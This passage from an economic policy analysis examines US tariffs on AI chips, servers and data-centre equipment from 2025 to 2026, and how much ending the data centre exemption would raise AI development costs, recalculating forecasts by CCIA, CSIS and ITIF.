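If progress doesn't slow, the delay stays at about two months and doesn't grow from year to year. It doesn't shrink either, because a competitor that doesn't pay the levy benefits from the same improvements and stays about two months ahead.

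## The American tariffs on chips and servers since 2025

American AI companies have paid almost no duty on accelerators. The United States has taxed most other imports since April 2025 and put a separate 25 per cent tariff on AI chips in January 2026, but both times it exempted nearly all the machines that go into American data centres. The tariffs have still raised AI builders' costs, because they apply to transformers, cooling equipment, metals and other data-centre equipment and materials.

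### The emergency tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump declared the trade deficit a national emergency and announced tariffs on most US imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president wide control over foreign commerce in an emergency. A 10 per cent tariff started on 5 April. Higher rates for 57 economies were due on 9 April, including 32 per cent for Taiwan and 25 per cent for South Korea, but Trump suspended most of them for 90 days almost immediately. The total tariff on Chinese goods rose to 145 per cent after several rounds of retaliation.

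The order exempted semiconductors by customs code. A bare chip falls under the code for integrated circuits, which was exempt. Once a factory mounts the chip on a board, customs treats it as part of a computer, a category that was not exempt. Patel and colleagues pointed out that a GPU board from Taiwan therefore faced the full tariff rate on Taiwanese goods.

They also found a way round it. Goods from Mexico and Canada paid nothing if they met the rules of origin in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which normally require that most of a product come from the region. For certain computer goods, however, the agreement waives this test and treats them as North American wherever they were made. Three customs codes in that group cover the hardware that AI companies buy:

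- 8471.50, for assembled servers
- 8471.80, which Nvidia uses for the baseboards that hold its GPUs in a server
- 8473.30, for computer parts, including the boards of Nvidia's GB200

A server full of Taiwanese processors could thus enter duty-free from Mexico. TSMC sends finished processors to Foxconn and Wistron, which mount them on boards in Taiwan or Mexico, and other contractors build the boards into servers and racks. Mexico had historically supplied 75 to 80 per cent of American server imports, but its share had fallen to about two thirds by 2024, probably because more of the GPU servers came from Taiwan. Foxconn was building a $900 million plant in Mexico for GB200 servers.

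The detour soon became unnecessary for most companies. On 11 April the White House issued *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257*, which widened the definition of semiconductors. Mondaq's *Trump administration clarifies scope of semiconductor exclusion from baseline and reciprocal tariffs* reproduces the new list, which covers every kind of computer, computer parts, chipmaking machines and much network equipment. Importers were to correct customs entries they had already filed, so few can have ended up paying the tariff even for that first week.

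The memorandum's exception applied only to the April order. A separate emergency tariff on Chinese goods, 20 per cent at the time and 10 per cent by January 2026, had no such exception. China supplies many computer parts but far fewer finished servers, so this tariff probably added a little to the cost of some machines.

The Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs in February 2026. The ruling hardly affected server prices, since most servers had been exempt for ten months. It mattered more for the electrical and cooling equipment in data centres, which had not been exempt. Tariffs based on other laws remained in force, including the new one on AI chips.

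### The proclamation of January 2026

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows the president to restrict imports that the Commerce Department finds to be a threat to national security. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the government need not show that foreign sellers broke a trade rule or harmed an American industry. Commerce delivered its report on chips in December 2025 but did not release a public copy. According to the president's summary in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it needs.

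The resulting tariff took effect on 15 January 2026. An import owes 25 per cent of its value if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It falls under one of the three customs codes listed above. The duty applies in addition to any rate set by a free-trade agreement, so shipping through Mexico doesn't avoid it.
2. It is, or contains, a logic chip within one of two performance bands. One band covers a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The other covers a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200.
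3. The importer cannot claim an exception for the way the product will be used.

The tariff uses TPP and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, to single out individual products. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* names two, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The makers' specifications show why closely related chips are not covered.

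| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Inside a band? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | about 3,350 | No |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | about 20,900 | 5,300 | No |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | roughly 36,000 to 40,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H100 and MI300X fall outside the tariff because their memory is slower. The B200, a newer and much more powerful chip, is above both bands. So the tariff doesn't cover the hardware that American AI companies most want to buy, whatever they intend to do with it.

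For chips within the bands, the seven exceptions cover most uses in the United States:

- data centres
- repairs and replacements
- research and development
- use by startups
- consumer products outside data centres, such as gaming, personal computing and cars
- civil industry outside data centres, such as factory robots
- the public sector

The Commerce Secretary may add other exceptions. With the existing ones, the duty falls mainly on chips that enter the United States for testing and then go on to China, and White & Case conclude that it is a way to collect the government's promised share of those sales. Drawback, the refund that importers can usually claim when they re-export goods, would have defeated that purpose, but the proclamation rules it out.

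The original instructions did not explain how importers should prove that they qualify for an exception. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) advises companies to certify the end use, keep records and separate exempt stock from the rest. A mistake could mean paying $112,500 in duty on a $450,000 server with eight H200s, while the paperwork should cost little compared with the machine.

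The data centre exemption was also provisional. The proclamation required Commerce to update the president by 1 July 2026 on the market for chips used in American data centres, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* reported in late August that Commerce had not published the update. The president may still have received it, since the proclamation did not require publication. Data centre operators still had no official indication of whether the exemption would last.

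### $143 billion of imports

The best figure for how much the tariff missed comes from *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), in the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES. It reports that in the first half of 2026 the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units, which are whole computers and servers despite the name, almost all of it without paying the duty. For comparison, Patel and colleagues put American imports of all data-processing machines and related equipment at $127 billion for the whole of 2024.

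A 25 per cent duty on the whole category's $143.2 billion of imports would have raised about $36 billion in half a year if companies had imported just as much. That is not the value of the data centre exemption. Hsiao credits the exemption for the machines entering untaxed, but a server built around B200s would owe nothing even without it, and the category also includes ordinary servers, desktop computers and workstations with no accelerator of this class.

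Forecasts such as CCIA's apply the rate to all imported computing equipment in data centres. For the tariff to apply that widely, the government would have to widen or abolish the performance bands as well as end the exemption. It could change the bands in the broader tariff that it has been planning since January.

### The broader tariff under preparation

The proclamation describes the 25 per cent tariff as the start of a two-phase plan. After trade negotiations, Commerce recommended broader tariffs on semiconductors at a "significant" rate and an offset programme under which companies that invest in American chip production would pay less. The president reserved the right to extend the tariffs to chipmaking equipment and to products that contain chips.

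Politico reported in late August that officials were considering a version of the chip tariff that would cover laptops, game consoles and data centre servers. Another idea was to give each country its own tariff rate and quota, with guidance for its largest chipmakers. On 2 September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that he wanted to tie tariff relief to investment in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). He summed up the policy as "if you build here, you don't pay" and compared it to the administration's tariffs on medicines, which also gave relief to companies that manufactured in the country.

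How much AI developers would pay depends on who counts as building in the United States. TSMC is expanding there, so a generous rule might exempt many of the chips it makes in Taiwan. A rule based on the company that imports the server, or the factory that assembles it, could result in a very different tariff on the same machine. By late August the administration had not published the details of the offset programme, and Lutnick had not given them in his remarks.

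Taiwan's cabinet says that Taiwanese chips will enter the United States duty-free within a quota and face a tariff of at most 15 per cent beyond it, with no other tariff on top, according to *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* from UDN, a Taiwanese news site. If the general American rate is lower, Taiwan will get that rate. The economics ministry says the terms come from an investment memorandum signed early in 2026 and also cover goods made with chips. Semiconductors, computers and communications equipment make up more than 70 per cent of Taiwan's exports to the United States, according to the ministry's statement in UDN's *美232半導體關稅？經部：台美 MOU 預先獲最惠待遇* (2026). This account of the deal comes only from Taiwan's government, and the main benefit has yet to apply because Washington had not announced the broader tariff by 26 November.

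If buyers paid all of a 15 per cent tariff on hardware, the cost of developing AI would rise by about 7 per cent, using the same assumptions that give 11.5 per cent for a 25 per cent levy. The quota could reduce that increase, depending on its size. If Taiwan ships more than the quota allows, the excess chips are taxed at 15 per cent, and the market price will tend to reflect that. Companies with a share of the quota would then sell duty-free chips at the higher price and keep the difference, so AI developers might see little of the saving. If the quota covers everything Taiwan ships, there is no duty to pass on.

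Servers assembled in Mexico contain Taiwanese processors, but Taiwan's tariff terms might not apply to them. White & Case noted in January that trade negotiators had not fully settled how to determine a product's origin. For AI companies that buy these servers, the answer may matter as much as the headline tariff rate.

### The Section 301 proposal of November 2026

After the Supreme Court ruling, the administration began rebuilding its general tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which explicitly authorises tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices, but only after an investigation. The first set took effect in July 2026 and was based on countries' failure to keep out goods made with forced labour. The rate for Taiwan is 10 per cent, with exemptions for 2,231 product lines. Taiwan's economics ministry says the goods subject to the tariff come from traditional industries,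 which suggests that servers are not the main target.

On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) found that 14 economies had unfairly encouraged excess manufacturing capacity. It proposed tariffs of up to 15 per cent on goods from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the European Union and Switzerland, and higher rates for some others, reaching 35 per cent for Vietnam. According to Mint, the proposal exempts chips, servers, data storage and most chipmaking machines unless they come from China.

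Two provisions protect AI hardware. One excludes goods already subject to Section 232 tariffs, and the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* lists semiconductors among them. It's unclear whether this exclusion would cover a server that owes no Section 232 duty because of its destination or its chips. The other, in the annex, exempts IT equipment regardless of its use, according to 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*, a report in the Korean newspaper ETNews. USTR made no finding on Mexico, the main alternative route for servers, so that route is also unaffected for now.

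The proposal is less favourable to China, with a tariff of up to 10 per cent on Chinese technology products and no exception for those already subject to Section 232. Older tariffs on Chinese goods, dating from 2018, would still apply on top. American AI builders buy few complete servers from China, so the proposal would affect them mostly through parts.

The exemption for chips is odd, given that USTR used the chip industry as evidence against Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and China. In its report on Korea, USTR warns that the country's growing memory production could lead to oversupply, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea’s chip expansion*. AI companies faced a memory shortage in 2026, but USTR is concerned about what happens when the new factories open. It may prove right, but more Korean memory would make accelerators cheaper to build. A tariff that discouraged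 such investment could raise the cost of computing even if chips stayed exempt.

For equipment that is not exempt, the increase would be smaller than the headline rates suggest, because the forced-labour tariffs are deducted from the proposed tariffs. For Taiwan and four other economies, ordinary customs duties are deducted too. A Taiwanese cooling unit now subject to a total rate of 10 per cent would be subject to 15 per cent. Lithium-ion batteries, which data centres use for backup power, and some parts for chip-testing equipment are not exempt.

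None of these measures had taken effect by early December 2026. USTR will take comments until 5 January 2027, begin hearings on 25 January, and must announce its final decision by 11 March. Sheppard's *Capacity For More Tariffs?* (2026), a law firm's analysis from 4 December, found no effective date in the announcement. USTR could still change the exemptions, and the notices include higher alternative rates for countries that fail to satisfy Washington in negotiations, which would be 25 per cent for Taiwan and Korea.

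### What AI builders have paid

The duty on accelerators and servers for American data centres has been close to zero. The remaining tariff costs come from the building, its power and cooling equipment, and parts shipped separately from the server. The useful estimates of these costs are forecasts from April 2025, when rates and exemptions were changing almost daily.

Patel and colleagues went through the equipment piece by piece. Power and cooling account for about 70 per cent of the cost of a data centre building, but this includes installation, and the equipment alone is usually half or less. Exposure to imports varies a lot:

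| Equipment | Share made abroad or exposed to tariffs, April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Large transformers for substations | About 80% imported |
| Smaller transformers near the building | Less than half imported |
| Backup power units | More than half assembled abroad; battery cells, about a quarter of the cost, largely imported |
| Diesel generators | Mostly assembled in the United States, with the engine made there |

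One forecast of a mid-to-high single-digit percentage rise in power and cooling costs assumed a flat 20 per cent tariff on all countries. The forecast rise is modest partly because large data centres tend to buy domestically made equipment. Schneider Electric, a major supplier, told investors that 83 per cent of its North American cost of goods was not imported, excluding Mexico and Canada.

Patel and colleagues' most alarming estimate was that optical modules would cost 25 to 40 per cent more. These modules connect servers by converting electrical signals to light, and most come from Asia. The estimate was soon out of date because it used the country rates announced on 2 April. Most of those rates were suspended a week later, and the 11 April exemption includes the customs code under which optical modules usually enter. Patel and colleagues also expected chipmaking equipment to cost American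 factories 15 per cent more, but the 11 April memorandum exempted it too.

Metals have had no comparable relief. The United States imposed Section 232 tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and aluminium in March 2025 and doubled them that June. A similar order later covered copper products. Data centres use these metals in their frames, cables, transformers and switchgear. Buying American metal does not fully avoid the added cost, since domestic prices tend to rise too.

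An upper limit on the tariffs' effect on the price of computing can be estimated from the $2.21 chip-hour, in which hardware makes up 77 per cent of the cost and the building 11 per cent. The inputs below are deliberately high, and the share of metal in the building's cost is an assumption.

| Cost increase | Rise in chip-hour cost | Rise in development cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building costs 9% more | 1.0% | 0.6% |
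| Power, cooling and cables inside the rack, 8% of hardware cost, pay a 15% tariff | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Metals, a tenth of building cost, become 50% more expensive | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| All of these together | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The real figure is probably lower, because some of the metal is already counted in the 9 per cent and there is no separate tariff on the cables and power supplies in racks that arrive fully assembled. Even the upper figure is small beside the 11.5 per cent increase that a 25 per cent levy on the hardware could cause. Confirming it would require invoices or customs records for the equipment itself, because rents are too erratic.

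Patel and colleagues worried more about the cost of borrowing. They argued that tariffs could raise interest rates and frighten investors, which would slow data centre construction even if the machines were exempt. In their worked example, raising the required return from 10 to 11 per cent adds 2.3 per cent to the cost of a chip-hour, almost as much as all the equipment tariffs combined. It is hard to say how much of any change in borrowing costs came from tariffs, because interest rates respond to many other things. Investment did not collapse, and a shortage of chips held back American AI companies in 2026 far more than tariffs on chips did.

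## What ending the data centre exemption would cost

Ending the data centre exemption alone would cost AI companies little, because the January 2026 tariff targets only two chips. The cost would be large if the government also extended the tariff to all advanced chips and the servers that contain them, as it has been considering. A 25 per cent tariff that broad would probably raise the cost of developing AI by 5 to 10 per cent if buyers paid all of it.

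The main forecasts come from CCIA, CSIS and ITIF, and all three argue against a broad tariff. CCIA's members would pay much of the duty, and CCIA also funded the CSIS brief, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups.

### CCIA's 15.6 per cent

CCIA starts by multiplying three numbers:

equipment's share of data centre spending × imported share of that equipment × tariff rate = 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 15.6 per cent

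It treats the result as a tax on building a data centre in the United States. McKinsey expects $2.7 trillion of American data centre investment from 2025 to 2030, and CCIA subtracts a sixth of that to exclude 2025. On the remaining $2.25 trillion, the tax comes to $351 billion over five years, or about $70 billion a year, assuming builders don't change their plans.

CCIA then divides the builders into three groups and estimates how much of its planned investment each would cancel, postpone beyond 2030 or move abroad:

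- The largest cloud companies, which pay for about 60 per cent of the buildout from their own cash, would lose 10 per cent.
- Independent developers and AI cloud firms such as CoreWeave, which account for 30 per cent and borrow heavily, would lose 40 per cent.
- Smaller corporate projects and others that could easily go abroad, the last 10 per cent, would lose 20 per cent.

The weighted average is 20 per cent, or $450 billion. CCIA counts each lost dollar of investment as a dollar of lost GDP, which gives $90 billion a year, or 0.29 per cent of the economy. It then estimates job losses using Okun's law, a rule of thumb that unemployment rises by half a percentage point when output falls 1 per cent below its potential. In a labour force of 170 million, that puts about 243,000 jobs at risk.

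These inputs vary a lot in quality.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment's share of spending | 78% | Market research for 2024 |
| Imported share of equipment | 80% | Midpoint of a World Trade Organization range of 70–90% |
| Pass-through to builders | Close to 100% | Assumption |
| Planned investment, 2026–2030 | $2.25 trillion | McKinsey forecast, spread evenly over the years |
| Split between kinds of builder | 60, 30 and 10% | CCIA's estimate, with no source given |
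| Investment lost in each group | 10, 40 and 20% | CCIA's judgement |
| GDP lost per dollar of investment | $1 | 65 cents of direct American value, times a multiplier of 1.7, rounded down |

Raising the import share from 70 to 90 per cent raises the tax only from 13.7 to 17.6 per cent, although The Next Web considers the 80 per cent share the assumption that matters most. Trade data also support the result. CCIA's inputs imply that data centre builders import about $281 billion of equipment a year. Hsiao reports that the United States imported computers and servers at a rate of $286 billion a year in the first half of 2026. The match is partly luck, since the computers and servers category includes office computers and leaves out network gear and many parts.

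*The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom*, an analysis of customs data from autumn 2025 by the economics newsletter Apricitas, independently estimates what an earlier exemption was worth. It calculates that without the exemption, importers of computers and parts would have paid an extra $8.9 billion that year at the general 10 per cent rate, or $19.2 billion at the rates for individual countries. Both figures assume that companies would have imported just as much.

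It is less certain how much of the tariff sellers would pass on to builders. When the number of chips is fixed, sellers may have to absorb part of a tariff. If builders paid only half, the tax would be 7.8 per cent.

### How many projects would stop

The $450 billion estimate depends mostly on the share of investment that each group would lose, and CCIA gives little evidence for those shares. Independent developers account for 12 of the 20 percentage points. CCIA argues that these developers' investors expect returns of 11 to 19 per cent and that a 15.6 per cent rise in costs would use up nearly all the cushion.

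The figure of $2.21 per chip-hour assumes $54,000 of equipment and building per accelerator and a return of 10 per cent a year. If the tariff adds 15.6 per cent to that $54,000 and rents don't change, the return falls to about 3.6 per cent, which is less than most developers pay to borrow. So CCIA is right that such projects would fail at the old rents.

But rents would probably rise. CCIA assumes that chip sellers would pass the whole tariff on to data centre builders, and its argument about returns works only if the builders could pass none of it on to their customers. If a fifth of planned capacity disappeared, customers would compete for what was left. A 16 per cent rise in rents would restore the 10 per cent return and make some of the lost projects worth building again. Developers that had promised a customer a fixed price but had not yet bought the chips would be the most exposed.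 Others in the group, such as Vantage, mostly lease out buildings and power, so their tenants would pay the tariff on the servers.

The only cancelled project CCIA cites is a 600-megawatt expansion of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which fell through in March 2026 because of financing strain, not tariffs. Better evidence comes from early 2026, when some cloud companies delayed or abandoned data centres after server makers raised their prices. This shows that higher equipment costs can stop projects, but not how many they would stop.

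For the largest companies, even CCIA's figure of 10 per cent may be too high. When President Trump proposed a 100 per cent chip tariff in August 2025, Eadicicco (2025) reported for CNN in *‘An existential threat’* that experts did not expect it to slow these companies down. Dallas Dolen, who leads PricewaterhouseCoopers' technology practice in the United States, said that cost is not the main concern of a rich company that believes its survival is at stake. No broad chip tariff has tested this prediction.

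CCIA also modelled three milder tariffs. The last column below divides the share of investment lost by the tax.

| Tariff | Tax on building | Investment lost | GDP lost a year | Jobs at risk | Loss per point of tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, servers included | 15.6% | 20% | $90bn | 243,000 | 1.3 |
| 10%, servers included | 6.2% | 10% | $45bn | 122,000 | 1.6 |
| 25%, servers spared | 4.7% | 8% | $36bn | 98,000 | 1.7 |
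| 10%, servers spared | 1.9% | 4% | $16bn | 43,000 | 1.9 |

The overall response of 1.3 is reasonable and matches a published estimate, cited by ITIF, that purchases of computing and communications goods fall 1.3 per cent when their price rises 1 per cent. The pattern across the rows is harder to accept, because CCIA's figures show the largest loss per percentage point of tax under the mildest tariff. If investors have a cushion that a 15.6 per cent tax would use up, a 1.9 per cent tax should stop very few projects, so the loss per point should be smallest for the mildest tariff.

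CCIA probably also overstates the damage when it converts lost investment into lost GDP. It counts a project delayed until 2031 as never built. By using a multiplier of 1.7, it assumes that the electricians and equipment for a lost project would otherwise stand idle, which is unlikely when transformers and skilled workers are scarce. It also leaves out the revenue from the duty. If a fifth of the investment disappeared, the rest would still yield about $56 billion a year in duty at full pass-through, which the government could spend or use to cut other taxes.

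CCIA doubled its estimate in October. Its *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) puts $900 billion of investment at risk between 2027 and 2031, or $180 billion a year, along with 474,000 jobs. The tax is still 15.6 per cent, so the increase comes from a larger forecast of data centre spending. If the lost share is still a fifth, the new forecast is about $4.5 trillion. TechRadar's *AWS says 100 proposed AI data center bans will cause damage* cites a higher Brookings Institution estimate of $10.3 trillion for data centres and related infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. These dollar totals reflect the expected size of the buildout more than the tariff, and the percentages are easier to compare.

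The October update adds that the number of computers the United States imported from Mexico fell 9 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose three and a half times. CCIA concludes that the trade deficit with Mexico has grown because servers have become more expensive, and that taxing them would push prices up further. But a 2025 AI server has far more computing power than an ordinary server from 2019, so much of the increase in value probably reflects a different product and is poor evidence of a price spiral.

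### CSIS's four scenarios

CSIS estimates the direct cost of a chip tariff to data centre builders but doesn't predict cancellations. It looks at four tariff designs, with rates of 25, 50 and 100 per cent, and starts from the same $2.7 trillion buildout, of which about $1.44 trillion goes on chips.

Scenario A, the broadest design, taxes all imported chips and every product that contains them. CSIS says that a 100 per cent tariff would raise the cost of the buildout by $1.44 trillion, to $4.14 trillion. That increase equals the full value of the chips, but CSIS says in the same paragraph that only 60 per cent of them are imported. Applying the tariff to only that share would reduce the increase to $0.86 trillion.

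Scenario B exempts chips but taxes products that contain them. CSIS finds that this reduces the burden by only about a fifth, because roughly 80 per cent of imported chips arrive inside other products. CCIA's estimate for exempting servers relies on this finding, so the two forecasts are not independent on that point.

Scenario C exempts Taiwan, which would leave 15.8 per cent of data centre chips subject to the tariff. A 100 per cent tariff should therefore raise the total price of the chips by 15.8 per cent. CSIS uses double that, 31.6 per cent, and applies it to $1.2 trillion of chips instead of $1.44 trillion. It gets $379 billion, but its own inputs give $228 billion.

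Scenario C has a second problem. CSIS gets 15.8 per cent by subtracting Taiwan's 44.2 per cent from the 60 per cent of chips that are imports. That is correct if 44.2 per cent is Taiwan's share of all the logic chips that Americans use. If it is Taiwan's share of imports, the tariff would still apply to 33.5 per cent of the chips, and the published figure would be closer to the truth than the correction. CSIS thinks 44.2 per cent may be too low for data centres, and a higher share would reduce the cost of this scenario further.

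| Scenario | CSIS, 100% tariff | Recalculated, 100% tariff | Recalculated, 25% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. All chips and products containing them | $1.44tn (53%) | $0.86tn (32%) | $216bn (8.0%) |
| B. Chips spared, products taxed | A fifth less than A | $0.69tn (26%) | $173bn (6.4%) |
| C. Taiwan exempt | $379bn (14%) | $228bn (8.4%) | $57bn (2.1%) |
| D. Firms that invest in the US exempt | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

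The percentages are increases in the cost of the whole buildout. Scenario D adds an exemption for companies that have factories in the United States or have promised to build them. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC have all made such commitments, so CSIS expects little extra cost. Scenario D is also the closest to what Lutnick has described.

For a 25 per cent tariff, CSIS's corrected figure is 8 per cent, about half of CCIA's 15.6 per cent. CSIS's figure is lower partly because it counts only the chips in the equipment and partly because it uses a lower import share, 60 per cent. That share is an average for all chips, and almost nobody makes accelerators or high-bandwidth memory in the United States, so CCIA's import share is the better guess for data centres. Combining CSIS's chip share with CCIA's import share gives a tax of 10.7 per cent.

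### ITIF's growth model

ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* estimates the effect of a chip tariff on the whole economy. A 25 per cent tariff would raise the average rate on chips by 22.6 percentage points, because the United States already charged 2.4 per cent. ITIF assumes that the price of all information and communications technology (ICT) rises by the same amount. The rest takes four steps:

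fall in purchases = 22.6% × 1.15 = 26%

lost imports = 26% × $48.1 billion = $12.5 billion

fall in ICT capital = $12.5 billion ÷ $396 billion = 3.2%

loss of GDP growth = 3.2% × 0.06 = 0.19%

The 1.15 is the elasticity of demand. ITIF cites the estimate of 1.3 but uses the lower figure because businesses respond less to price than consumers do. Using 1.3 would barely change the result, giving a loss of 0.21 per cent. The 0.06 comes from research on how much output rises with a country's ICT capital.

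The loss grows if the tariff lasts. At 25 per cent, it reaches 0.60 per cent in the tenth year, and ITIF puts the cumulative loss at $1.6 trillion. A 10 per cent tariff reduces growth by 0.06 per cent at first and 0.17 per cent in year ten. A 50 per cent tariff reduces it by 0.40 per cent at first and 1.94 per cent in year ten.

Both dollar figures in the calculation are questionable. The $48.1 billion covers only chips imported on their own and leaves out the servers that carry most AI chips into the country, so it makes the estimated loss too small. The $396 billion covers only the ICT equipment of American manufacturers and leaves out the cloud companies' data centres, so it makes the estimated loss too large.

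The ten-year results also wrongly leave out nearly everything Americans spend on computers other than imported chips. ITIF says that the country's ICT capital would shrink by 13.8 per cent in the first year of the tariff. You get that number if $396 billion of equipment loses 22.8 per cent of its value in a year and the only new investment is the $35.6 billion of chips still imported. On the same arithmetic, the stock would shrink by 10.7 per cent with no tariff, so most of the decline comes from the omission.

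In a May 2025 version of the model, ITIF claimed that the government would lose more in other taxes than it collected from the tariff, with a net loss of $165 billion in the tenth year. That claim also depends on the growth estimates. ITIF is in line with standard economics in arguing that taxing an input to most modern industries reduces growth, but its model does not reliably show by how much, and it does not address AI specifically.

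### What developers would pay

The data centre forecasts can be converted into AI development costs using the same chip-hour and the same assumption that compute is 60 per cent of a developer's costs. The table assumes that cost increases are passed on in full at every stage, and it uses the recalculated figures for CSIS's scenarios.

| Forecast | Rise in building cost | Rise in chip-hour cost | Rise in development cost |
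|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA, 25%, servers included | 15.6% | 16% | 9.7% |
| CCIA, 10%, servers included | 6.2% | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| CCIA, 25%, servers spared | 4.7% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| CSIS scenario A, 25% | 8.0% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| CSIS scenario C, 25% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| CSIS scenario D | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Even in CCIA's main case, ending the exemption would set a developer back only about seven weeks, if the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year.

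CSIS's commentary *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* warned in August 2025 that a 100 per cent tariff would price smaller laboratories out of frontier computing, while large companies would absorb the cost. It forecast that the price of AI servers would rise by as much as 75 per cent. A 25 per cent tariff would affect large and small developers more evenly, because their rents would rise by a similar percentage, though a small laboratory on short-term contracts would face the increase sooner.

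### The case for reshoring

The administration wants a tariff because the United States depends on Taiwan for nearly all its most advanced chips. A war or blockade would do far more harm to American AI than a 10 per cent rise in costs. Each company that buys the cheapest chip adds to this dependence but does not bear the risk it creates for everyone else, which is a respectable economic argument for government action. CSIS accepts that the national security interest is real. None of the three forecasts includes the value of reducing the risk of depending on Taiwan.

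Lutnick has promised to spare companies that build in the United States, so the tariff is partly a threat to make them build there. White House spokesman Kush Desai, quoted in Baxtel's *Trump Admin Considers Semiconductor Tariffs On Data Center Servers*, says the president's policies have already secured hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in chipmaking. If the threat is enough to get factories built, AI developers may never pay much of the tariff.

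It is hard to know how much of the investment is due to tariffs. The Semiconductor Industry Association counts $630 billion in commitments across 140 projects, but CSIS credits the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories, with more than half a trillion dollars of private investment. ITIF would rather extend that law's tax credit, now 35 per cent and set to expire at the end of 2026, than use tariffs.

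Cost is less of an obstacle to reshoring than the tariff's critics suggest. CCIA and CSIS both point out that TSMC's chips cost 50 per cent more to make in Arizona than in Taiwan. But an H100 costs about $5,300 to make. If every part cost 50 per cent more in the United States, the chip would cost about $2,650 more to make, while a 25 per cent tariff on a $25,000 accelerator would be $6,250. A tariff of about 11 per cent would be enough to offset the extra cost.

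Time and labour are more serious obstacles. New factories take years to start production, and CSIS reports that the industry may be unable to find 67,000 of the 115,000 new workers it needs by 2030. On present plans, the United States could make nearly 30 per cent of advanced logic chips by 2032, after most of the buildout that CCIA and CSIS discuss. Until then, data centre builders will often be unable to avoid the tariff by buying American-made chips.

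Officials have considered phasing the tariff in, according to Baxtel. The five-year exemption that CSIS proposes would work similarly, with tariffs rising as American factories reach production targets. A phase-in would reduce the cost in the years when builders have no alternative, but it would also encourage them to import as many chips as possible before rates rose.

### Building abroad instead

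A data centre in Finland or Canada can import its servers from Taiwan without paying an American tariff. If the tax were 15.6 per cent, CCIA's figure, building there instead of in the United States would save almost $6 billion on a one-gigawatt site costing $38 billion. CCIA expects the most benefit to go to Canada, Ireland, the Nordic countries and the Gulf, where the big cloud companies already have sites.

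CCIA counts a project that moves abroad as a loss, just like one that is cancelled. Both mean less work for American construction workers, but an AI developer can still rent the chips in a foreign data centre. Training doesn't need to happen close to customers, and training, research and internal use made up about two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If foreign capacity were plentiful, American cloud companies could not charge much more for this kind of work than foreign sites did, and developers would avoid most of the tariff.

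Foreign capacity is limited. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the $450 billion that CCIA expects builders to cancel, delay or move equals about 12 gigawatts. India, one of the more ambitious new markets, had about 1.6 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in August 2026 and could reach nearly 8 by 2030, according to Mint's *Trump threatens ‘tremendous tax’ on US firms building data centres abroad*. New sites anywhere need power and permits, and some also need American export licences for their chips. The tariff would probably affect where companies put their next projects more than it would move existing plans.

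### The threatened tax on foreign data centres

On 20 November 2026, President Trump threatened to remove even that option. He told reporters that American companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built data centres in other countries. He gave no rate, start date or list of companies, and said he had not yet told his own officials. He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", and said he would not allow a project in Finland.

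It is unclear whether Trump could impose a tax on US companies that build data centres overseas. Bragg (2026) points out in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask for its approval. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres*. The Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February. Export licences might be an easier tool, since the Commerce Department controls them. In November it began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for the United Arab Emirates, Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. But Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule for Brazil and Southeast Asia has an exception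 for certain US-related companies, which favours American builders abroad, while the tax would penalise them.

Ending the exemption could affect large investments. *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (Deutscher, 2026) lists Amazon's plan to invest €18 billion in Germany in 2027, partly in data centres, and Google's €13 billion commitment to computing infrastructure in Finland. Many such sites exist because customers want fast responses or local law requires companies to process data in the country, and a site in Texas would not meet those needs.

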